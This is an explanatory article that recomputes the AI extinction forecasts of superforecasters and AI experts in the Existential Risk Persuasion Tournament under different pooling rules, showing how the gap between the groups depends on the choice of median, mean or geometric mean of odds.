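# AI extinction forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recomputed under different pooling rules

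## The tournament, the question and the ways of pooling answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise with 169 participants, from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, and experts in fields that bear on large risks to humanity. Among other things, FRI asked them how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts.

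A pooling rule is a formula that turns many people's probabilities into a single probability. The median is one of several in common use. When the answers differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, changing the rule can move the result by more than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The size of that gap therefore depends on the pooling rule as well as on what the people in each group believe.

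### How the tournament ran

FRI and its co-author Rose Hadshar describe a process in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts as they went. Later in the tournament, the teams mixed superforecasters with experts. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, counted 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them.

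Nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, so for years after 2030 FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those whose predictions were closest scored higher. FRI also paid prizes for good rationales. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though there were only five of these experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better in this scoring because they were better at predicting one another, which could simply mean that they knew each other's views.

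*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. If the participants had converged, the choice of pooling rule would hardly matter, since any sensible rule gives nearly the same result when the answers are similar.

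### The extinction question and its published medians

Participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. This is a severe threshold. Several teams argued that remote and isolated populations alone number more than 5,000 and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Forecasters who gave extinction a low probability could still be quite worried about AI. On a separate question about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians for 2100 were much higher, at 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

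FRI published these medians for extinction. The last column, calculated from them, is the gap ratio: the AI experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| By the end of | Superforecasters (N=88), published | AI experts (N=29), published | Gap ratio, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 7.9 |

The gap between the two groups is largest in 2100 when measured in percentage points and largest in 2030 when measured as a ratio, so whether it grows or shrinks over time depends on the measure.

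The medians also depend on which forecasters are included. After the tournament, FRI ran a follow-up survey, which 78 superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts answered. FRI then recomputed the medians of the forecasts these respondents had given in the tournament, and got 0.225% for the superforecasters and 2% for the AI experts. Leaving out ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered their median by about two fifths.

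FRI's label for the second group, "domain experts", needs some care. In the table it means the AI experts only. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that presented the results, the median domain expert puts extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, but those figures cover extinction from any cause, and the experts there come from all the tournament's fields. The two pairs of numbers are easy to confuse. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives 6% and 1% as the all-cause figures at one point in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, and at another point recalls them, with an "I think", as the figures for AI. (The overall head count has a slip of its own. Hadshar's post gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which cannot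 be right if 88 superforecasters answered the AI question, so the two totals are presumably the wrong way round.)

Two analysts independently classified applicants' expertise by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements, according to a footnote in FRI's report quoted in a comment under the announcement. Another comment there quotes the report's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common. McCluskey wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. These details don't show that the experts were wrong, but they do make 3%, the median of 29 volunteers, a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

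Participants also stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their views. lbiii's *AI extinction before 2100* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus with the same threshold of 5,000 people, opened in August 2024 and has shown a forecast of 2%. A different crowd answers it, so it is weak evidence of what the XPT's participants would forecast now.

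### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability *p* is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. The odds of the same event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. For small probabilities, the two are almost equal. For example, a probability of 0.4% corresponds to odds of 0.004016.

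Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even chance has log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative values. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The steps from 0.001% to 0.01% and from 0.1% to 1% are therefore both about 2.3 units, although the second is a hundred times larger in percentage points. The dispute over pooling rules is largely about whether those two steps should count as equally large.

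People also use this scale inconsistently when answering. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in FRI's report, in which asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. An FRI employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly held considered views already and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be large, and nobody in the exchange cited a test on either group.

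### Three pooling rules

Suppose *n* people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. For the 29 AI experts, that is the fifteenth answer. With 88 superforecasters there is no single middle answer, so the usual convention is to average the forty-fourth and forty-fifth. FRI focuses on medians and discusses that choice for about three pages in its report.

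The arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is the sum divided by the number of people:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool with equal weights, takes one more step. One converts each answer to odds, multiplies all the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

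pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the log-odds and converting the average back gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds, and is easier by hand. Odds are used so that the result does not depend on whether the question is about extinction or survival. If the pooled probability of extinction is 2%, pooling the same people's probabilities of survival gives 98%. A geometric mean of the raw probabilities lacks this property. Pooling by log-odds fails if even one answer is exactly 0%, because zero has no logarithm.

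### Five answers worked by hand

Take five invented answers: 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%.

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | −13.816 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −9.210 |
| 0.4% | 0.004016 | −5.517 |
| 3% | 0.03093 | −3.476 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.847 |

The median is the third answer, 0.4%. The five percentages add up to 33.4101, so their arithmetic mean is about 6.7%. The log-odds add up to −32.866 and average −6.573. Raising *e* to that power gives the geometric mean of the odds, 0.001397, which is equivalent to a probability of about 0.14%.

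The same five people's forecasts give 0.14%, 0.4% or 6.7%, depending on the pooling rule. The highest figure is about 48 times the lowest, a much wider gap than the factor of 7.9 between the published medians for 2100.

Changing one answer at a time shows where each result comes from.

| Change | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.14% |
| Highest answer from 30% to 60% | 0.4% | 12.7% | 0.18% |
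| Middle answer from 0.4% to 1% | 1% | 6.8% | 0.17% |
| Lowest answer from 0.0001% to 0.000001% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.056% |

The most worried person's 30% makes up nine tenths of the total used to calculate the arithmetic mean. If the other four people had all answered 0%, the mean would still be 6%. The geometric mean of odds is most sensitive to the least worried person, at least in this example. Changing that person's answer from one in a million to one in a hundred million cuts the pooled figure by more than half, although hardly anyone could say what evidence would separate those two beliefs. The median moves one for one with the middle answer and doesn't change if the highest or lowest answer becomes more extreme.

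### Why the rules agree on close answers and part on scattered ones

If the answers are 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%, the median and the arithmetic mean are both 3%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 2.9%. The logarithm is nearly linear over such a short range, so averaging log-odds gives almost the same result as averaging probabilities. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the logarithm curves sharply and the two averages diverge.

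There is a rough formula for how far. If people's log-odds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the probabilities are small, then

arithmetic mean ≈ geometric mean of odds × e^(σ²/2)

The arithmetic mean is about 1.3 times the geometric mean of odds when the standard deviation equals a factor of two in the odds (σ = 0.69), and about 14 times when it equals a factor of ten (σ = 2.30). The ratio grows this steeply because the formula squares σ. The formula overstates the ratio for very scattered answers, like the five above, because no real answer can exceed 100%.

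The median and the geometric mean of odds are equal when the log-odds are distributed symmetrically, and they differ when one tail is longer than the other. In the five-answer example, the odds for the lowest answer are about 1/4,000 of the odds for the middle one, while the odds for the highest are only about 107 times those for the middle one, so the longer lower tail pulls the geometric mean of odds below the median.

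All of this concerns a single group, and the gap between two groups behaves a little differently. Suppose that the AI experts' answers had exactly the same pattern as the superforecasters', with every odds figure multiplied by eight. The medians would then differ by a factor of about eight, and so would the geometric means of odds. The arithmetic means would differ by nearly as much, as long as the probabilities stayed small. Scatter alone does not make the gap depend on the rule. For that the two groups have to be scattered differently, and on the same bell-curve assumption the relation is

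gap ratio of arithmetic means ≈ gap ratio of geometric means × e^((σ²ₑ − σ²ₛ)/2)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the experts' log-odds and σₛ that of the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters disagree among themselves more than the experts do, the arithmetic mean narrows the gap, and in the opposite case it widens it.

A few people would be enough to have this effect. Two answers of 30% among 88 superforecasters would add 0.68 percentage points to the group's arithmetic mean, which is more than the group's published median of 0.38%. The median doesn't show whether such answers exist, so estimating the gap under another rule requires the individual forecasts, or at least some figures on their spread.

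## The extinction forecasts recomputed under each rule

The AI experts' median for 2100 is 7.9 times the superforecasters', a difference of 2.62 percentage points, or 2.09 in log-odds. Hadshar's post gives enough medians to repeat the comparison for the other dates and for two smaller groups of participants.

| Forecasts pooled by median | Superforecasters, published | AI experts, published | Gap ratio, calculated | Gap in points, calculated | Gap in log-odds, calculated |
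|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, everyone | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 | 5.30 |
| 2050, everyone | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| 2100, everyone | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 | 2.09 |
| 2030, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 3 | 0.0002 | 1.10 |
| 2050, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.002% | 0.08% | 40 | 0.08 | 3.69 |
| 2100, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.088% | 0.24% | 2.7 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
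| 2100, follow-up survey respondents | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.78 | 2.20 |

The gap ratio ranges from 2.7 to 200 even though every row uses the same pooling rule. Much of that variation comes from very small groups. The top fifth contains only five AI experts, so their median is one person's answer, and the drop from 200 to 3 for 2030 deserves little weight.

FRI has released the individual forecasts, from which anyone can calculate exact group means. The published summary statistics are enough to compare all three rules for the participants as a whole, but they give only bounds and rough estimates for the two groups separately.

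### All participants in one pool

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the 163 answers to the AI extinction question, including those from experts in other fields. Seven people had answered exactly 0%, six of them superforecasters. Grilo left those seven out, and the arithmetic means and geometric means of odds below leave them out too, whereas FRI's medians for the full groups presumably count them. (Putting a tiny positive number in place of each zero would lower the geometric mean of odds further.)

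Grilo worked in annual risk. He turned each person's probability for the whole period from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, which is 78 years, into the constant yearly risk that would produce it:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − risk to 2100)^(1/78)

The third column below undoes this step.

| Statistic, zeros excluded | Annual risk, published | Risk from 2023 to 2100 | Status of the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
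| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.00009% | calculated |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | about 0.45% | calculated |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% | calculated |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | roughly 4% to 8% | bound |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% | calculated |
| Highest answer | 3.19% | 92% | calculated |

Grilo calculates that, in annual terms, the arithmetic mean is 21.8 times the geometric mean of odds. Part of that difference comes from using annual units.

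The median converts cleanly, because annualising never changes the order of the answers. Whoever was in the middle stays in the middle, and one can convert that person's annual figure straight back. (With 156 answers the median is the average of two middle ones, which makes no practical difference.)

The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to annualising. If one person says 1% and another says 92%, their annual risks are 0.0129% and 3.19%, so the second is about 247 times the first instead of 92 times. Averaging the two annual risks and converting the result back to 78 years gives 72%, whereas the plain average of 1% and 92% is 46.5%. Annualising gives the most worried people extra weight, and converting the mean back does not remove it.

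We can still put limits on the mean of the original answers. Converting the annual mean of 0.120% directly gives 8.9%, which is too high because it assumes that all 156 people gave the same answer. The mean would be lowest, at about 3.5%, if 3.8% of people had given the highest recorded answer, 92%, and everyone else had answered practically zero. Neither extreme fits the percentiles that Grilo also published, which require, for example, at least eight people at 37% or above and half the pool at 1% or above. Repeating the calculation within those limits narrows the range to roughly 4% to 8%.

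Direct conversion gives 0.43% for the geometric mean of odds. The correct figure is higher, about 0.45%, because the odds over 78 years are more than 78 times the annual odds for people who gave high answers.

So over the whole period, the arithmetic mean is between 9 and 17 times the geometric mean of odds, which is less than 21.8 times but still more than the factor of 7.9 between the two groups' medians. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median could therefore create or erase a gap of this size without any change in what the forecasters believe.

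Grilo instead concludes that the level of optimism or pessimism matters much more than the method of aggregation, because the 95th percentile of annual AI risk is about 489,000 times the 5th. This is clearly right as a description of the participants. But the method still matters for the group's forecast, because people report all three pooled figures and nobody proposes to report the 5th percentile.

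His table also covers other causes of extinction, and the ratios between the risks depend on the pooling rule. The annual extinction risk from AI is about 10 times that from nuclear weapons by medians, but 5.8 times by both arithmetic means and geometric means of odds, even though those two rules are sensitive to opposite ends of the distribution. The pooled AI risk is 40% of the pooled risk of extinction from any cause by geometric means of odds, 45% by medians and 73% by arithmetic means. The sets of respondents differ a little from question to question, but hardly enough to explain these differences.

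### Bounds for each group

The published medians set a lower bound on each group's arithmetic mean. At least 44 of the 88 superforecasters answered 0.38% or more, so their mean is at least about 0.2%, even if the others all answered near zero. At least 15 of the 29 AI experts answered 3% or more, so their mean is at least about 1.6%.

The mean of the whole pool sets a ceiling on the mean of each group's non-zero answers. If the mean of all 156 answers is at most 8%, or 7.7% before rounding, the answers add up to at most about 1,200 percentage points. If the superforecasters contributed all of these points, the mean of their 82 non-zero answers would be 15%. The same calculation gives 43% for the AI experts, if the seventh zero was one of theirs.

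| Rule, for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap ratio | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.38% (published) | 3% (published) | 7.9 (calculated) | 1.0% (calculated) |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.2% to 15% (bound) | 1.6% to 43% (bound) | no useful bound | 4% to 8% (bound) |
| Geometric mean of odds | no useful bound | no useful bound | no useful bound | 0.45% (calculated) |

Those ranges are wide enough to allow almost any gap ratio, including one below 1.

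The two groups' geometric means of odds can't be usefully bounded separately, but the pooled figure links them. A pooled 0.45% means that the 156 log-odds average −5.40. Superforecasters gave 82 of those answers and everyone else gave 74, so a higher figure for one group requires a lower one for the other. If the other 74 people pool to 1%, the superforecasters pool to 0.22%, and if the others pool to 3%, the superforecasters pool to 0.08%. The superforecasters' figure would match their median of 0.38% only if everyone else pooled to about 0.54%, which seems low for a group that includes the AI experts. The superforecasters' geometric mean of odds is therefore probably below their median, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

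### How spread and skew move the gap

The bell-curve formula, with its factor of e^(σ²/2), fits the tournament's answers badly, and the reasons help show whether the gap should grow or shrink.

If the curve were bell-shaped, Grilo's 5th and 95th percentiles would imply a σ of about 4.0 for the whole pool, and the arithmetic mean would be about 2,800 times the geometric mean of odds. In annual terms, the actual ratio is only about 22, partly because the distribution is lopsided. In 78-year terms, the median odds are about 10,700 times the 5th-percentile odds, but the 95th-percentile odds are only 58 times the median odds. Most of the disagreement is between people who think the risk is small and people who think it is far smaller. This disagreement adds nothing to the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean of odds, which is why the pool's geometric mean of odds is less than half its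 median.

A single measure of spread is not enough, because the gap between the arithmetic mean and the median depends mainly on the upper half of the answers.

The other reason is that no probability can exceed 100%. The experts' median of 3% can therefore grow by a factor of at most 33, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% can grow by a factor of 263. As a result, high answers can raise the superforecasters' mean proportionally much further above their median than the experts' mean above theirs. This narrows the gap ratio even when forecasts vary as much within one group as within the other. The table below shows by how much, assuming each group's log-odds follow a bell curve centred on its published median. The spread is one standard deviation, given as a factor in the odds. A factor of ten is close to what the upper half of Grilo's pool implies.

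| Spread, superforecasters | Spread, AI experts | Mean, superforecasters | Mean, AI experts | Gap ratio of means | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9% | 11.5% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2% | 11.5% | 9.3 | 10.3 |

These means are calculated illustrations, not estimates of what the groups said. The medians and geometric means of odds stay at 0.38% and 3% in every row, a ratio of 7.9. The arithmetic mean narrows the ratio in three of the four rows but widens the gap in percentage points in all four.

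Other surveys are consistent with the mean and median moving closer together as answers rise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, or 3.2 times the median. In the paper's own survey, the audience at a debate-style public event at Harvard University answered a similar question. Their median fell in the 40% to 60% band and their mean was 50.5%, so the two were practically the same. Grilo's pool has a lower median, 1.0%, and its mean is four to eight times that. The three populations are different and answered differently worded questions, so the results support the general pattern but don't give a multiplier for the tournament's experts.

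### What the individual forecasts suggest

In FRI's released data, the answers for 2100 from 27 of the 29 AI experts are spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about one in a thousand and near certainty. The other two answers are orders of magnitude lower. The superforecasters' answers cover about eleven orders of magnitude, with a dense cluster near zero. With zeros excluded, the standard deviation of the logarithms is roughly similar in the two groups, but that measure combines the upper and lower tails, and each tail matters for different pooling rules.

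The experts' arithmetic mean was roughly 12.5%, judging by the pattern of their answers. Twenty-seven answers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 92% would average about 13.5%, and two more near zero would lower the average by about one percentage point. The gap ratio would then be smaller than 7.9 only if the superforecasters' mean exceeded 1.6%. Their answers would have to add up to about 140 percentage points, and five answers of 30% would be enough to reach that total.

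The arithmetic mean probably narrows the gap ratio for 2100. On the same estimate, the AI experts account for about 360 of the pool's points, which leaves between 280 and 830 for the superforecasters and about 45 experts in other fields. For the ratio to narrow, the superforecasters would need half of the smallest possible remainder, or a sixth of the largest. The mean almost certainly widens the gap in percentage points, since even a superforecaster mean of 5% would leave 7.5 percentage points between the groups, compared with 2.62 between the medians.

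It is harder to tell whether the geometric mean of odds would widen or narrow the gap ratio. The superforecasters' long lower tail suggests that it should widen the ratio, because it would pull their figure down further than the experts'. But there are only 29 experts, so each has about three times as much influence on the group's result as a superforecaster has. Moving one answer from the median to one in 100 billion, the lowest non-zero answer in Grilo's pool, would cut the superforecasters' pooled odds by about a fifth and the experts' by more than half. If the two low experts had each said one in a million, they alone would bring a pooled 3% down to about 1.5%. With a superforecaster figure of 0.15% to 0.22%, the gap ratio would then be between 7 and 10, close to the ratio of the medians.

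### A firmer result for 2030

In an exchange under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, Grilo asked how the superforecasters' answers for 2030 could have a standard deviation of 2.6 when their median was one in a million and the highest answer on FRI's chart was 10%. An FRI analyst replied that the 2.6 was in percentage points and that the distribution was "decidedly un-Gaussian". The chart had also cut off the highest answers, the largest of which was 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament.

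A standard deviation that large sets a minimum for the mean. When all answers lie between 0 and 100, their variance (the square of the standard deviation) obeys

variance ≤ mean × (100 − mean)

For any given mean, the variance is greatest when every forecast is either 0% or 100%, and it then equals mean × (100 − mean). The standard deviation here is 2.6, so the variance is 6.76 and the mean must be at least about 0.07%, over 600 times the published median of 0.0001%. If none of the forecasts used to calculate that standard deviation exceeded 21.9%, 21.9 replaces 100 in the formula and the minimum mean rises to 0.31%.

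Even the weaker bound shows that the arithmetic mean shrinks the 2030 gap. For the ratio to stay at 200, the AI experts' mean for 2030 would have to be at least 13.5%, which is more than the rough estimate of their mean for 2100. A consistent group could not hold both views, because extinction by 2030 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100. Not every participant was consistent: one, quoted in a comment under Hadshar's post, complained that some people gave higher probabilities for 2030 than for 2050. Since extinction by 2050 is at least as likely as extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' mean for 2050 should also be at least 0.07%, more than twice their median of 0.03%.

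Very few forecasters could account for all of this. If one superforecaster had answered 21.9%, another 10%, and the remaining 86 almost zero, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 percentage points and the mean 0.36%.

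## The case for the median

Anyone who thinks that two high answers out of 88 shouldn't dominate a group's forecast has a reason to prefer the median.

FRI uses medians in both its announcement and its post on AI risk but doesn't argue for the choice in either. Hadshar refers readers to pages 20–22 of the full report for the reasons. The abstract of the 2025 journal article by Karger and colleagues gives no pooled figures, only the finding that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The usual statistical case for the median is especially strong when answers are as scattered as these.

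### What the median protects against

Changing one of the 29 AI experts' answers can move their median no further than the fourteenth or sixteenth answer in the original ranking. About half the group would have to change their answers to move it to 90%. By contrast, one superforecaster who switches from 0% to 100% raises that group's arithmetic mean by 1.1 percentage points, an increase three times the size of the group's published median. One expert who does the same raises the experts' mean by 3.4 points. The median's resistance to single answers is useful because nobody can check whether an extreme answer about 2100 is a considered view, a typing error or a gesture.

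The sizes of the small forecasts are also doubtful, which is probably the best argument for the median here. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. To use the median, one has to trust the size of the middle forecast but only the order of the others, so it doesn't matter whether someone who wrote one in a billion could have defended that number against one in a million.

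Changing the units doesn't change the order of the forecasts either, so the middle expert is the same whether the forecast is expressed as a probability of 3%, odds of 0.0309, or a yearly risk of 0.039%. The ratio of the expert median to the superforecaster median changes only slightly, from 7.9 in probabilities to 8.0 in yearly risk and 8.1 in odds.

That property applies only to answers already given. People might have answered differently if FRI had asked in other units, as the public's answers in its survey suggest.

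Finally, the median needs no special rule for people who answered exactly 0%. A zero counts as one more answer below the middle, just as one in a trillion would. Leaving out the six superforecasters who answered zero would still make a small difference, moving that group's median up three places in the original ranking of answers.

Shorter-run questions also provide some evidence for the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that median pooling improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, though that comparison doesn't include other pooling rules.

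### Reciprocal scoring and its target

Reciprocal scoring gives a different kind of reason to look at medians. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* three months before the tournament opened. They proposed randomly assigning skilled forecasters to separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. Organisers can therefore pay people within days for forecasts about events decades away.

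Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other might agree on a lazy answer. The paper gives an example in which three forecasters estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. For the careful answer to be the only equilibrium, the forecasters must believe that at least one of them will do the work whatever happens, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

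The second belief fit the XPT poorly. The two sides argued for four months without persuading each other much, and the journal article reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Accurately predicting the median may therefore reflect knowledge of the other participants more than knowledge of AI.

The choice of target also matters. The paper's practical proposal uses the median, but its formal model uses the average. In the model a forecaster's payoff is

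payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where *f* is the person's forecast, θ is the best possible forecast, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and *C(e)* is the cost of effort. The number α measures how much the person cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Each forecaster receives information drawn from a bell curve centred on θ, and on a bell curve the mean and the median are the same, so the substitution is harmless. In the XPT the mean for 2100 was several times the median, so a participant paid to predict the average should have aimed much higher than one paid to predict the median.

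Hadshar writes that tournament participants predicted "the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters", but doesn't specify which statistic. The median seems more likely, given the design paper. If so, FRI had a practical reason to publish medians, because it had asked participants to predict them. The median is also a sensible target for a prize, because one person can't shift it far to help a friend on the other team. Neither reason makes the median a better estimate of the risk.

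If the prize depends on distance in percentage points, it also gives people almost no reason to think hard about very small probabilities. Suppose the other team's median is 0.03%. Someone who predicts one in a million is wrong by a factor of 300, but misses by only 0.03 points, for a squared distance of 0.0009. Someone who predicts 4% when the other median is 3% has a squared distance of 1, over a thousand times as much. Karger and colleagues (2022) list this among the problems that a tournament on existential risk has to solve, since its scoring should reward fine distinctions between very unlikely events.

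### What the median leaves out

The median's resistance to extreme answers means it can also hide large changes in opinion. If 14 of the 29 experts raised their forecasts from 5% to 50% and the middle expert stayed at 3%, the median would still be 3%, but the arithmetic mean would rise by almost 22 percentage points. Someone who saw only the median would not know that nearly half the group now considered extinction as likely as not. Discounting one strange answer is prudent, but discounting 14 needs a further argument, for example that people who give high answers are systematically worse forecasters.

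Some listeners may not realise they are hearing a median. In the interview, Karger describes the experts' 6% forecast for extinction from any cause as "averaged across all of the experts", but FRI published it as the median.

The median can also be unstable when forecasts split into two distant groups of similar size. Suppose that 12 people say 0.1% and 11 people say 25%. The median is 0.1%. If one person switches from 0.1% to 25%, the median becomes 25%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 12.0% to 13.1%. Changing one answer can move the median only as far as the next answer in order, but that answer may be far away. FRI later brought together a similarly divided group of 22 people for a longer discussion of AI risk, with the sceptical side at 0.1% and the concerned side at 25%. The XPT experts' forecasts were spread more evenly, so their median is less likely to jump.

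Another problem appears when one adds up separate causes. These are the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100, as Hadshar gives them.

| Cause | Median, published |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes other than pathogens | 0.0043% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% |
| Sum of the above | 0.47% (calculated) |
| Extinction from any cause, asked separately | 1% |

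The listed causes add up to less than half of the total. Some of the rest may come from causes that FRI didn't ask about, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. But medians needn't add up even when the list is complete and each person's forecasts are consistent. If three people each see a 9% risk from a different cause and none from the other two, the median for every cause is zero and the median for the total is 9%. The arithmetic means do add up, at 3% for each cause and 9% for the total.

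It is hard to say how much of the missing half comes from this effect. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every risk and each gave consistent answers, the medians would add up exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high answers for AI also tended to give high answers for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which should limit the discrepancy but not remove it.

### How uncertain the middle answer is

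FRI's report gives 95% confidence intervals for the median risk of extinction from any cause. A commenter under the announcement notes that they are narrow, with the upper end only twice the lower for superforecasters, three times for the domain experts and five times for general experts on existential risk. Another commenter explains that this is possible even when individuals disagree wildly, because the interval describes what the median member of the group would say. Its width depends on the number of people and on how tightly the answers cluster around the middle, and extreme answers hardly affect it.

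The ranked answers give an approximate interval for AI alone. If the 29 experts were a random sample from a larger population, the range from the tenth answer to the twentieth would contain that population's median about 94% of the time. The approximation uses the same assumed answers as the earlier estimate of the experts' mean: 27 spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 92%, and two below 0.1%.

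| Position among 29 experts | Answer, calculated on that assumption |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.6% |
| 14th | 1.8% |
| 15th (the median) | 2.3% |
| 16th | 3.0% |
| 20th | 8.7% |

The fifteenth answer comes out near the published 3%, and the top of the range around it is 14 times the bottom. With the superforecasters' median fixed at 0.38%, the gap ratio could be anywhere from under 2 to 23. The range is only a rough guide, because people tend to round their answers to figures like 1% or 5%, and clusters of rounded answers near the middle would narrow it.

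The follow-up survey gives a check that doesn't depend on evenly spaced answers. Leaving out ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered the median from 0.38% to 0.225%. Those omissions can move the middle by at most five places, so the thirty-ninth answer was no higher than 0.225%. A 95% interval for the median of 88 answers runs from roughly the thirty-fifth to the fifty-fourth, so its lower end can't be above 0.225%. By the same reasoning, the experts' eleventh answer was at most 2%.

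These intervals account only for sampling error. The XPT's participants were volunteers, and according to a comment under the announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the experts who stayed were unusually worried or unusually calm, an interval calculated from their answers won't show it.

### The gap at different dates

The experts' median forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio falls because the superforecasters' median grows by a factor of 3,800 from 2030 to 2100, while the experts' grows by a factor of 150.

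The ratio of 200 is the least reliable of the three. It depends on a superforecaster median of one in a million, which looks like a round number people use to mean "hardly any chance". If the middle superforecasters had written one in ten million to mean the same thing, the ratio would be 2,000, but the difference in percentage points would still be 0.02.

The narrowing seems real, because it also appears in questions where the forecasts are larger. The table gives medians for catastrophe, the less severe outcome FRI also asked about, and for two questions from the follow-up survey. Both follow-up questions asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070.

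| Question | Superforecasters, published | AI experts, published | Gap ratio, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The follow-up questions went to slightly different sets of people and did not define extinction in detail, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the main forecasts. They are comparable with each other, though, and the ratio is less than half as large when the forecast period is a century longer.

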